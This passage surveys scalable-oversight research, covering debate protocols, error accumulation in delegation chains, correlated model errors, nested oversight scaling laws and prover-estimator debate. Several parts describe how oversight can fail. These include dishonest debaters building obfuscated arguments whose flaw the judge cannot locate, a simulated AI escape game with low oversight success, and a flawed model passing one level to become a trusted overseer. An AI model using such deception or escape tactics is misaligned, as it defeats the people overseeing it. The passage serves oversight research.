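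It is much harder to prove that a particular problem needs noticeably more than log₂ n queries. A problem with a circuit of s gates never needs more than log₂ s + 3, so a problem that needs log₂ n + 6 must require at least 8n gates. When the paper came out in February 2026, nobody had proved a lower bound that high for any specific problem in NP. According to *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026), the best proven bounds were about 5n for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, and 3.1n for circuits that can use any two-input gate. *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026) adds that one formal version of the standard proof technique cannot prove a bound above 5n.

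An unreleased OpenAI model broke that barrier in November by proving that circuits which check whether all the items in a list are different must grow faster than the list. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that the bound is n times a power of log n, and that two outside mathematicians spotted it in a paper about matrix multiplication. The model's proof concerned a different kind of network, but Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that the result carries over to ordinary circuits of two-input gates. Showing that a problem needs log₂ n + 6 queries would therefore no longer improve on the best known lower bound for circuits.

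A problem that only large circuits can solve may still be easy to judge, so the new result doesn't show that any judge has to read more. Suppose a list has a million items of 40 bits each, and Alice claims that two are the same. She gives their positions, which takes 40 bits. Bob uses 6 bits to say where he claims they differ, and the judge reads that bit in each item. The judge makes 48 queries in total, for a list of 40 million bits.

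### When each query is a human judgement

Reading 23 bits takes seconds, but a lawyer may need an hour to decide whether one clause is fair. The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore counts queries, which are the questions the judge puts to a human. It counts reading the transcript separately, as part of the judge's running time.

The debaters also need to know what people would say, but they predict this from their training, so developers pay people to answer only the judge's questions. After training, debates run without humans, and users accept Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

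The example of a legal contract in which every passage must be right comes from this paper. A single misplaced comma can cost millions, but no developer could pay experts to read a whole contract for each training label. In a debate, Alice records a judgement for every passage, Bob names one that he thinks is wrong, and a human reads that passage. One human judgement is enough, however many passages the contract has.

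The debate is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater's work is also limited. For a computation of T steps, that work grows roughly in proportion to T log T, so debating honestly takes little more work than doing the task.

Alice can also come up with the solution herself. A researcher might ask whether caffeine helps students learn and leave Alice to design a study, justify the design and carry it out. Bob can challenge any step of the justification or the work.

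Doubly-efficient debate needs few human judgements, but it requires a step-by-step argument of polynomial length that people could check in full if they had enough time. Many problems in PSPACE may have no such argument, so this version probably covers fewer problems than the original, in which the debaters have unlimited computing power.

### When people disagree

One judgement is enough only if everyone would answer the question the same way. When people would differ, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat each judgement as a random draw. In the caffeine study, Alice has to leave out papers with clear methodological flaws. For one paper, she might state that 75% of people would see such a flaw.

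Alice and Bob then decide together which answer the computation will use. Each picks a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point, so 0.62 and 0.71 give 0.33. Because 0.33 is below 0.75, the computation continues as if someone had found a flaw. The result is fair as long as one of them picks honestly.

If Bob thinks the 75% is wrong, he stops the debate. The judge then asks many people about that paper, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

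Alice could shift every probability by an amount too small for the judge to detect, and over a long computation these shifts could change the outcome. The protocol therefore requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if no judgement's probability changes by more than some amount, the probability of the final answer changes by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgements grows with K² but not with the length of the computation.

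The contract shows how restrictive this condition can be. Suppose one person judges each of 1,000 passages, and every passage has to be approved. If each passage's chance of approval falls from 100% to 99.9%, the contract's chance of passing falls to 37%. K is about 1,000, so the protocol would need at least a million judgements, which is far more work than reading the whole contract.

A computation that tolerates more error avoids this. If 101 people vote on each passage and each is right 95% of the time, K falls to about 3. Alice must then predict 101,000 votes instead of 1,000, but small errors in her probabilities hardly matter.

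Even with a small K, the published protocol needs far too many human answers to be practical. When K is 1, the judge collects about 20 million of them on the disputed step, because the protocol checks Alice's probability to within one part in 600. The theorem is still useful because this number stays the same however long the computation is.

### Asking only where the debaters disagree

A judge with two debaters never needs to ask an oracle more than one question, provided the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, call their method refereed query delegation. Whenever the judge would have asked the oracle something, both debaters answer instead. If they agree, the judge accepts the answer. The first time they disagree, the judge asks the oracle, finds out who was wrong, and from then on uses only the other debater's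 answers. The debaters' own questions to the oracle don't count towards the limit of one.

The method assumes that one debater is honest throughout. Otherwise, a debater could tell the truth in the first dispute and then lie freely. Canetti and colleagues suggest a remedy that requires one more query. At the end, the judge asks the debater who lost the dispute to name a false answer the winner gave, then checks that answer.

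One application of the method is choosing between two AI models that predict how proteins interact. Checking a prediction can require making the proteins in a laboratory and imaging them, so each query is very expensive. The judge needs a random sample of the proteins on which the two models disagree, but these may be extremely rare. To keep the sample fair, the judge has one debater state totals for each half of the range while the other picks a half to dispute, as in the count of prime numbers. The debaters then report what experiments show for the sampled proteins, and the judge repeats at most one experiment.

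With high probability, the judge ends up with a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times the better model's. For ε = 10% and a 1% risk of failure, the sample contains tens of thousands of proteins, so the debaters need very large laboratories even though the judge runs only one experiment.

Finding all the disagreements can also take the debaters exponential time. If they can only run the two models, they may have to try almost every possible protein. Reading the models' code doesn't solve this in general, because debaters who could always use the code to find the disagreements quickly could also solve the logic problem 3-SAT quickly.

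Canetti and colleagues note that a commercial application already uses an earlier protocol of this type for checking computations to give competing agents a reason to be truthful.

### When Bob cannot find the false claim

Bob may know that Alice's conclusion is wrong without knowing which of her supporting claims is false. In a large tree of claims, finding a false one could take as long as checking the whole tree. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, from October 2026, presents a protocol in which Bob doesn't have to find a false claim.

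Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support some statistical assumption, and lists 66 that do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrongly listed. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, his chance of finding a wrong one is about 26% or higher. If she had listed only 50 papers, a single wrong one could change the result, and Bob's chance of finding it might be as low as 2%. The protocol therefore lets Bob object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if he is right, she loses.

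The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity, or ρ. Bob chooses the probability of picking each sub-claim, and he wants to find a false one whichever set of errors has changed the result. The best chance he can guarantee is 1/ρ. For the list of 66 papers, ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9, and for the list of 50 it is 50. Bob can calculate ρ and the best probabilities without knowing whether any of the claims are true.

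Alice must then defend the sub-claim Bob picked by splitting it up in turn. After d levels, a human judges the last sub-claim. If Alice's original answer was wrong, the chance of catching her in one run is at least 1 in ρᵈ, so the debaters repeat the process many times.

If each claim is split into 99 sub-claims, three levels of splitting produce 970,299 claims at the bottom. If the limit on ρ is 4, each run catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1 in 64, so 293 runs have a 99% chance of catching it. Each run needs at most one human judgement.

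The protocol doesn't help with an argument in which every sub-claim must be true. If a contract has 1,000 passages and a single bad one can spoil it, ρ is 1,000 and Bob does no better than someone who picks passages at random. The protocol works well for the robust computations that Chen and colleagues studied. If the result stays the same when up to 10% of the answers are wrong, ρ is at most about 10.

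The same paper proves that no protocol can do much better for a given tree of claims if the only way to learn about human judgement is to ask for it. Any protocol that reliably gives the right answer needs on the order of ρᵈ queries. This bound counts Bob's queries as well as the judge's, so it is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge asks for only one judgement but Bob may have to work through all 970,299 claims to know where to point.

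The new protocol also gives a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate, an earlier method for the same class of problems. Under the new protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. In the earlier method, Bob's winning strategy could depend on Alice's in complicated ways, and the guarantee held only on average over many questions.

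## How do honest mistakes build up in a chain and in a tree?

In a debate, Bob looks for false claims because he wins by finding one. A chain or tree without an opponent has nobody looking for them, so an overseer's honest mistake may reach the final answer unnoticed.

Suppose each overseer independently makes a mistake 1% of the time. In a chain of 100 overseers, all of them are right about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). In a full binary tree with eight levels, which has 255 overseers, all of them are right only about 8% of the time.

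If three overseers do each job and the majority answer counts, the answer is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong, which has a chance of about 0.03%. The chance that every step is right is then about 97% in the chain and about 93% in the tree, but this takes three times the work.

The votes have to come at every step. If three separate chains of 100 overseers voted only at the end, at least two of the three would be free of mistakes 30% of the time, which is less often than a single chain would be.

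### Which mistakes reach the final answer?

Many mistakes don't change the verdict. In the fifteen-overseer tree for the three-digit game, a single mistake can overturn the verdict that Ann wins only if it comes from one of five overseers: the first overseer and those who judge 9, 91, 99 and 991. If the overseer who tests 911 wrongly reports that it isn't prime, Ann can still finish with 919. A mistake by any of the seven overseers who consider an opening of 1 is harmless because Ann can open with 9. If each overseer is wrong 1% of the time, all fifteen are right about 86% of the time, but the verdict is right about 95% of the time.

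In the chain for the same game, many of the same mistakes in testing numbers don't affect the final answer. But all eight overseers have to pass that answer back, and a copying mistake by any of them can make it wrong.

How many mistakes a tree masks depends on how its overseers combine answers. If an overseer answers "yes" only when both sub-answers are "yes", a mistake about one changes the result only when the other is "yes". If one "yes" is enough, a mistake changes the result only when the other sub-answer is "no". But if the overseer reports whether the number of yeses is odd, a mistake about just one sub-answer always changes the result.

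In the tree of 255 overseers, the final answer under the odd-or-even rule is right 50.3% of the time, almost a coin toss. If the levels instead alternate between needing both yeses and needing only one, and the mix of answers repeats from level to level, a mistake has about a 62% chance of getting past each overseer above it. The final answer is then wrong about 15% of the time.

Compounding error rates can therefore be too pessimistic. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula for the failure rate of a chain of d agents, 1 − (1 − e)ᵈ, where e is each agent's error rate, but calls it a "coarse upper bound".

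A single mistake in one of Barrington's five-value chains always makes the final number wrong, because every change is reversible and so two different numbers can never later become the same. The chain of 64 for the three-digit game finishes without a mistake only about 53% of the time.

### Computing with unreliable parts

The person who counts the votes can make mistakes too. John von Neumann studied this problem in 1952. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), he reasoned that reliable machines must be possible because animal brains carry out long computations with noisy components.

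His main tool was a gate that outputs the majority of three inputs. Suppose each input is wrong with probability a, and the gate itself reports the opposite of the majority with probability ε. The output is then wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3a² − 2a³).

The table shows what happens when the first inputs are wrong 30% of the time and each level of gates votes on the results of the level before.

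| Gate's own error rate | After 1 level | After 3 levels | After 5 levels | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 6% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 27% | 22% | 18% | 15% |
| 20% | 33% | 37% | 40% | 50% |

The threshold for ε is 1/6, or about 16.7%. When the inputs are only slightly better than guesses, a perfect majority vote multiplies their advantage over guessing by 1.5. The gate's noise then multiplies that advantage by 1 − 2ε. The advantage grows only if 1.5 × (1 − 2ε) is more than 1, which requires ε to be below 1/6.

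Voting preserves answers but doesn't compute new ones, so von Neumann kept several copies of each intermediate answer and alternated steps of computation with steps of voting. Tan, Ho and Chuang (2023) state in *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* that a circuit of N gates grows by a factor proportional to log(N/δ), where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. For a fixed δ, squaring the number of gates at most doubles this factor.

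Von Neumann's analysis allowed an error rate of only 0.73% per gate. Later researchers found exact limits for formulas, circuits in which each gate sends its result to only one other gate, as in a delegation tree whose overseers share no answers. Hajek and Weller proved that the limit for gates with three inputs is 1/6. For two inputs, Evans and Pippenger showed that formulas can compute anything if the error rate is below about 8.9%. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, proved that no choice of two-input gates can raise this limit. Above it, formulas can reliably compute only functions that depend on a limited number of inputs, however large the formula.

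This was hard to prove because a noisy gate can sometimes strengthen a signal. In one of Unger's examples, when one fact changes, the chance that each input is 0 shifts by 10 percentage points. An OR gate that errs 10% of the time increases that shift to 12.8 points. Unger showed that such gains can't continue and that the signal fades over many levels.

Overseers who consult more colleagues can tolerate more noise. The tolerable error rate is about 23% with five inputs and 30% with nine, and approaches 50% as the number of inputs grows. Tan and colleagues found that two-input gates can tolerate error rates up to 1/6, instead of 8.9%, if they have a third output that signals an error. This suggests letting overseers answer "something is wrong here" instead of forcing them to choose yes or no.

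A chain that passes along a single yes or no has no such threshold. Each overseer hears only one answer and has nothing to compare it with, so any error rate above zero eventually makes the answer little better than a guess. If each overseer errs 1% of the time, the answer is right only 57% of the time after 100 overseers. Correcting mistakes requires several overseers at each link.

Even with voting, the final answer can't be more reliable than the last overseer to handle it. If the person who reports the result misreports it 1% of the time, earlier votes can't remove that 1% error.

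### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested voting in a very long chain of language-model calls. The task was Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models working alone almost always failed beyond five or six disks.

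Meyerson and colleagues used a new call of gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for each move. The prompt contained a strategy for the puzzle, the current positions of the disks and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the new positions, and a program passed both to the next call. For each move, the program collected at least three replies and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other.

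Suppose each call is right with probability p, and all the wrong calls agree with each other, which is the worst case. Waiting for a lead of k votes then gives the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If each call has a 1% error rate and the target is a 90% chance of completing the whole task correctly, a lead of two votes is enough for 100 steps, four for a million and seven for a trillion.

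This works only if the program votes on small steps. If each call made 1,000 moves before a vote, most calls would contain a mistake, and by the same formulas the cost would be more than 10,000 times as high.

The system completed all the moves without an error. Nearly all moves needed only a few votes, but one took 18 rounds. The program also threw away replies that were too long or in the wrong format, since these often came from a model whose reasoning had gone wrong. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

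Using a new call for each move also helped. In Meyerson and colleagues' tests, the error rate per move stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports results for models that each handled a whole chain of dependent steps. Seven older models all scored zero by 11 or 12 steps, and GPT-4o mini dropped from 100% at four steps to 0% at five. The paper attributes this to errors that multiply, with 5% per step as its example, but independent errors at that rate would leave 54% of twelve-step chains correct. These models must have become much less reliable at each step as the chain grew longer.

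The Hanoi experiment shows that a chain of weak workers can follow instructions almost indefinitely. It provides little evidence about whether they can work out the instructions themselves, because the researchers supplied both the strategy and the division into steps. An overseer checking a research plan has to work out how to divide it.

### Checking and starting again

A reliable check can take less work than voting. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, proved that a chain of n steps can need on the order of n log n model calls if nothing reveals whether a step was right. With a perfect check after each step, the expected work, measured in steps, is n(1 + c)/(1 − ε), where ε is the error rate and c is the work of a check relative to a step. The factor of log n disappears because the check catches a wrong answer before the next step builds on it.

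If checks take a lot of work, an overseer can check several steps at once and return to the last approved point when a check fails. Longer intervals between checks require fewer checks but lose more work after each failure. The best interval is about √(c/ε) steps.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 multiplications and additions on numbers of up to 16 digits. The model made a mistake in 4.9% of steps, and a check took 0.874 times as much work as a step, so the formula gives an interval of about four steps between checks. Without checks, 51 of 100 chains were correct, close to the 45% expected if errors were independent. With a check every four steps, one chain in 100 failed, and the average work rose from the equivalent of 16 steps to about 25.

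The checks had an unusual advantage, because a program could merge four of these steps into one multiplication and one addition. An overseer checking four steps of a legal argument has no such shortcut. The researchers also found that some steps were much more error-prone than others, so the 4.9% error rate is only an average.

They got a similar result on 70 chains of 16 maths problems in which each problem used the previous answer. GPT-6 Astra got every link right in 64 chains when it solved each chain in one call, and in all 70 when it solved one problem per call and checked each answer.

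### When overseers make the same mistake

Voting corrects a mistake only if the other voters don't share it. Suppose every overseer gets the same 1% of questions wrong. A majority vote then gets those questions wrong too, however many overseers vote.

| Type of mistake | Votes per step | All 100 links right | All 255 tree nodes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 37% | 8% |
| Independent | 3 | 97% | 93% |
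| Half shared, half independent | 3 | 60% | 27% |
| All shared | any number | 37% | 8% |

Language models share many of their mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. If the models' mistakes had been independent, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time.

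Kohli measures this with an effective number of votes, k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 give 2.2 effective votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. Cleverer ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy. The test included many sentences on which the 100 people disagreed, so some of the models' "mistakes" were reasonable minority views. But the effective number of votes was just as low in a test where the models chose the better of two responses.

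Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models in a large panel are wrong together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 maths problems to 67 models and found that all the models were wrong on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, whereas the pairwise correlations predicted only about 2.3%. A vote that picks one of the models' answers could therefore score at most 94.8%.

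Shared mistakes do the most damage when the models choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Using better models may not make errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer. Errors across repeated calls to one model were independent enough for Towers of Hanoi, where every step was simple and similar. Copies of a model judging a difficult legal question are more likely to make the same mistake because of a misconception they all share.

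A mistake at one step can also cause mistakes at later steps. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) describes a five-step tax calculation in which misclassifying a product can bias the later decisions about the country, the tax rate and any exemptions. Voting separately on each later step doesn't help if all the voters start from the same wrong classification.

### Systematic human error

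People also make the same mistakes as one another. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) considers a tree of questions where people answer those at the bottom. If their errors are random, one remedy is to ask more people. If nearly everyone misunderstands a question in the same way, the conclusion has to rest on different questions.

Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. In the proposed debate, before the argument starts, Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of all questions as unreliable. He can replace people's answers to those questions with anything he likes. If both sides play optimally, Alice wins only if she has an argument that holds up whichever questions Bob marks and whatever answers he substitutes.

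Bob's rule could cover too many questions to write down, so Irving suggests a form of cross-examination. The judge asks a saved copy of Bob about each question as it comes up and rewinds the copy each time. The judge also tests the copy on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't mark too many.

It is hard to decide which questions to include in the fraction. Suppose people are wrong on only one in 1,000 of the questions they normally see, and most of the questions they get wrong contain double negatives. If training leads the debaters to ask mainly questions with double negatives, people could be wrong on most of the questions they get. Developers can see which questions the trained debaters ask, but a low error rate on ordinary questions doesn't show that people can answer the debaters' questions.

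Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, objected that counting ordinary questions could also make the rule far too strict. The questions relevant to any one debate may be a tiny fraction of all possible questions. Bob could then mark all of those relevant questions as unreliable, and Alice would lose even when she was right. Wei Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε without an independent source of right answers.

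Irving replied that developers could sometimes estimate ε by comparing people's usual answers with those of larger, more expert teams who take more time. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the debates stopped producing useful work and then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that the second option "isn't amazing", since it sets ε by what is practical rather than by what is safe. The first option is better but can't detect mistakes that the experts share.

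### Experiments with trees of model calls

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with several kinds of teams across 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, all with matched computing budgets. In the arrangement closest to a shallow delegation tree, a coordinator divided the task among other agents and combined their results.

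This arrangement scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits naturally into separate parts. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%, on a planning game in which each step limits the next. Part of the loss comes from the fixed token budget, because agents that use tokens to coordinate have fewer left for planning.

The teams also differed in how far mistakes spread. By the researchers' measure, agents that worked separately without checking each other amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. Unlike a program that only collects the answers, a coordinator can catch a wrong sub-answer before using it.

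Adding levels can make answers less accurate. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) tests models that write code to split up a long text and call themselves on the parts. For Qwen3-Coder, deeper recursion lowered the average score because the model often made syntax errors and its sub-calls made more of them. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reproduces the method and also finds that a second level reduced accuracy. DeepSeek v3.2 took more than twelve minutes to answer one question, partly because it kept making new calls to check information it had already found.

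*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) argues that long chains of reasoning face the same risk, and that trees have an advantage. Once a sub-call returns its answer, the system discards the sub-call's working, so confused reasoning there can't mislead the rest of the tree unless it affects the answer. A wrong answer still goes up to the parent.

### When each level oversees a stronger one

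The chains discussed so far have overseers of about the same ability. In nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often such a chain would succeed.

They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. An overseer with rating G beats an opponent with rating H with probability

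1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer wins half the time against an opponent with an equal rating, and about 9% of the time against one rated 400 points higher. Each model had one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, because the two roles require different skills. Engels and colleagues then examined how these ratings changed with a model's general ability, as measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers.

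Adding levels to a chain narrows the gap in ability at each level, so each win is more likely. But every level has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each level. The table applies their formula to a target that is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, assuming that each point of general ability adds one point to both ratings.

| Levels | Overseer has an 800-point advantage at equal ability | Neither side has an advantage at equal ability |
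|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 83% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 88% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 85% | less than 0.01% |
| 20 | 78% | practically 0% |

When the task favours the overseer, five levels are best in this example, because further levels add more chances to fail than they remove, but when it favours neither side, one level is best. So splitting a large gap into small ones helps only if an overseer can reliably beat an opponent of its own ability.

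Engels and colleagues tested 15 language models on four games: a debate before a judge, the party game Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a simulated attempt by an AI to escape from a company. They fitted ratings to the results and calculated how likely oversight would be to succeed if the final model were 400 points more capable than the first overseer and the chain had the best number of levels.

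| Game | Chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Flaws in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses at random is right half the time, so the figure for debate is less encouraging than it looks. More capable judges won more debates, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In debate, Mafia and the simulated escape, overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did, so the best number of levels rose with the gap in general ability. For flaws in code, the opponents gained more, and two levels were best only for a middle range of gaps.

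These estimates come from single games, since the researchers never ran a chain of several levels. The opponents were models playing a role, and the most capable models in the study are now far weaker than the best available. The calculation also treats each level as independent, but if a model with a hidden flaw passed the first level, it would become the trusted overseer at the second.

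## Do the PSPACE claims hold when models do not play optimally?

The proofs that debate and amplification reach PSPACE assume that models play optimally and that the overseer can carry out any polynomial-time strategy. Checks and votes can correct honest mistakes, but they don't make a model optimal.

Irving and colleagues did not expect real machine learning systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. They argued that with debate, the limits would come from the models and their training, not from weak supervision. This holds for real models only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they left as a question for experiments.

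Debate reaches only NP when models do not play optimally. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* attributes this remark to Irving and colleagues, whose paper makes it about a judge who assesses answers directly. One reader of the post could not find the debate version in that paper, and took the remark to mean ordinary proof-checking. The limit is NP on either reading, because a judge can check a proof no matter who produced it, but a debater may win only because the opponent made a mistake.

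### Can a physical machine play optimally?

A commenter under *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* argued that the guarantees therefore don't cover real models:

1. Nobody can build a physical machine that solves problems outside P.
2. Optimal models trained by amplification, debate, market making or recursive reward modelling would solve problems outside P.
3. So no physical machine can be optimal under these schemes.
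4. The safety arguments for the schemes are about optimal models, so they don't show that any real model is safe.

"Can" here means "can in practice". A laptop could solve a problem in PSPACE if it ran for long enough, but a formula with 100 variables has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations of values. Testing them all at 10¹⁸ per second would take about 40,000 years. The argument for debate also assumes that P is smaller than PSPACE, which nobody has proved. The argument for amplification doesn't need this assumption, because in the limit amplification reaches EXP, which is certainly larger than P.

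Another commenter replied that the classes are an analogy, with P standing for what a person can do and PSPACE for what the person can supervise. The argument's first premise then becomes the claim that no machine can solve a problem that a person can't, which is much less plausible. Taken literally, the assumptions would imply that no machine could ever outdo a person, because people could solve everything in P and machines could solve nothing beyond it. This commenter compared the results to proofs that a learning algorithm converges under ideal conditions. Real training never meets those conditions, but an algorithm still deserves more trust if it is adapted from one with such a proof.

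The critic answered that the post states its assumptions literally. Hubinger accepted that arguments about optimal models may not apply to real ones, but did not think this necessarily counted against the schemes. It means researchers have to find guarantees that hold when models do not play optimally.

The critic is right about the theorems, which don't cover models that are only nearly optimal. In a long game, a single bad move can reverse the result. But a model can be very useful without solving everything in PSPACE. One commenter imagined an AI that invents a new method for estimating a wind turbine's efficiency. That problem was always in P, but nobody had written the program. For work like this, overseers only need the honest side to win whenever the models know the right answer, even if play is imperfect. The analogy suggests that it would, but experiments with people soon gave reasons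 for doubt.

### A flaw that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes experiments in which humans debated physics problems before human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong but could not say which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

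They illustrate it with prime numbers. A computer can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. If 91 were prime, for example, 2⁹⁰ would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 91. It leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't give its factors, 7 and 13. Tests like this are fast even for RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Finding the factors is far harder, and no one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it on an ordinary computer.

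Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that exactly one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which without factoring the number. If he guesses, Alice splits the range he picked into ten smaller ones. After about 308 rounds, they reach a single number. Bob's chance of guessing right every time is about one in 10³⁰⁸, so the judge almost certainly finds that Alice's last claim is true.

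In the earlier dispute over the number of primes below 128, Bob could find the wrong half by counting the primes himself. Here, optimal play would require him to do something for which no practical method is known.

Alice can also make Bob's complaint about his own argument. If Bob presents a proof that his test for primes is reliable, she can say that it must contain an error she can't locate. Every step the judge checks in Bob's proof is correct, but so is almost every step in Alice's argument. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice. Bob could explain that an error in a short proof is much easier to find than a factor of a huge number, so the fact that nobody has found one is evidence that the proof is correct. But the dishonest arguments in their physics debates had no such obvious giveaway.

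They also give a general recipe. Suppose Alice wants to defend the false claim that a drug is safe. She picks something that nobody in the debate knows, such as whether a certain gene affects how people absorb the drug, and makes two claims:

- The gene affects absorption.
- If the gene affects absorption, the drug is safe.

In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its condition is true and its conclusion is false. So the "if" statement is false if the gene has an effect, and the claim about the gene is false if it has none. Bob may know from experience with similar drugs that this one is dangerous, but he can't tell which claim to dispute. Alice can split each claim again using other unknown facts. After 20 rounds, she has 1,048,576 claims, exactly one of which is false.

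Honest arguments can be just as long and fragile. In some of the physics debates, the judge had to be at least 99% sure about individual steps to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable to expect.

They had hoped that debate with cross-examination would let overseers supervise problems in NEXP. They concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, overseers can trust only conclusions in MA, a version of NP in which the checker may make random choices. This is close to the NP limit for a judge who checks answers directly. The overseer can still trust an argument if it is short enough to check in full, or if it could be wrong only by containing many errors, because random checks would then find one.

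Amplification has the same weakness. A model may split a question into parts that it can't answer and combine its guesses into a wrong result. As a commenter on the post points out, overseers can't always tell such a tree of questions from a good one without expanding all of it.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explores one remedy. Bob multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in some range. If she claims to know and is wrong, he can prove it because he knows the factors. If she admits that she doesn't know, her confident claims about the original number look false too. But Bob can't always make up a question whose answer he secretly knows. For some puzzles based on cryptographic functions, it is hard to produce even one puzzle together with its solution. The researchers also didn't know how to define when two questions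 are similar enough for this test to be fair.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, makes claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice must then show that a particular estimate is wrong. If neither can find the flaw, Bob wins.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* sets out these steps:

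1. Alice answers the question "yes" or "no", and Bob gives the probability that the answer is "yes". A random draw with that probability produces an answer, and Alice gets a small reward if it matches hers.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the question into q sub-claims.
3. Bob estimates how likely every combination of true and false sub-claims is.
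4. A random draw from these estimates makes each sub-claim true or false, which together give an answer to the question. The protocol compares this answer with Bob's earlier probability. If Alice called a probability of 30% too low, she gains 0.7 when the answer is "yes" and loses 0.3 when it is "no".
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debate continues with that one in the same way.
6. After d levels, a human judges the last claim, and this judgement replaces the random draw.

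If Bob's estimates at one level agree with those at the next, Alice gains nothing on average, since 30% of 0.7 equals 70% of 0.3.

In the debate about RSA-2048, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that all are equally likely. Each of Alice's claims is then 90% likely to be true. For simplicity, suppose a human could check a whole range directly. If Alice picks a range and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so her average gain is zero. She can gain on average only if she knows something about the factor's location that Bob's estimates leave out.

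The paper proves that some Bob can always prevent this with only moderately more computing power than Alice. The proof starts with a Bob who considers all combinations equally likely. Whenever Alice has a way to profit on average, the proof adjusts Bob's estimates to remove it, and after a limited number of adjustments she has none left. Nobody could run this procedure in practice, because every adjustment uses the true answers, which may take exponential time to find. The proof therefore shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training would produce him. The guarantee also requires Bob to respond to a fixed Alice, so training has to let him adapt to her strategy.

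### What stability rules out

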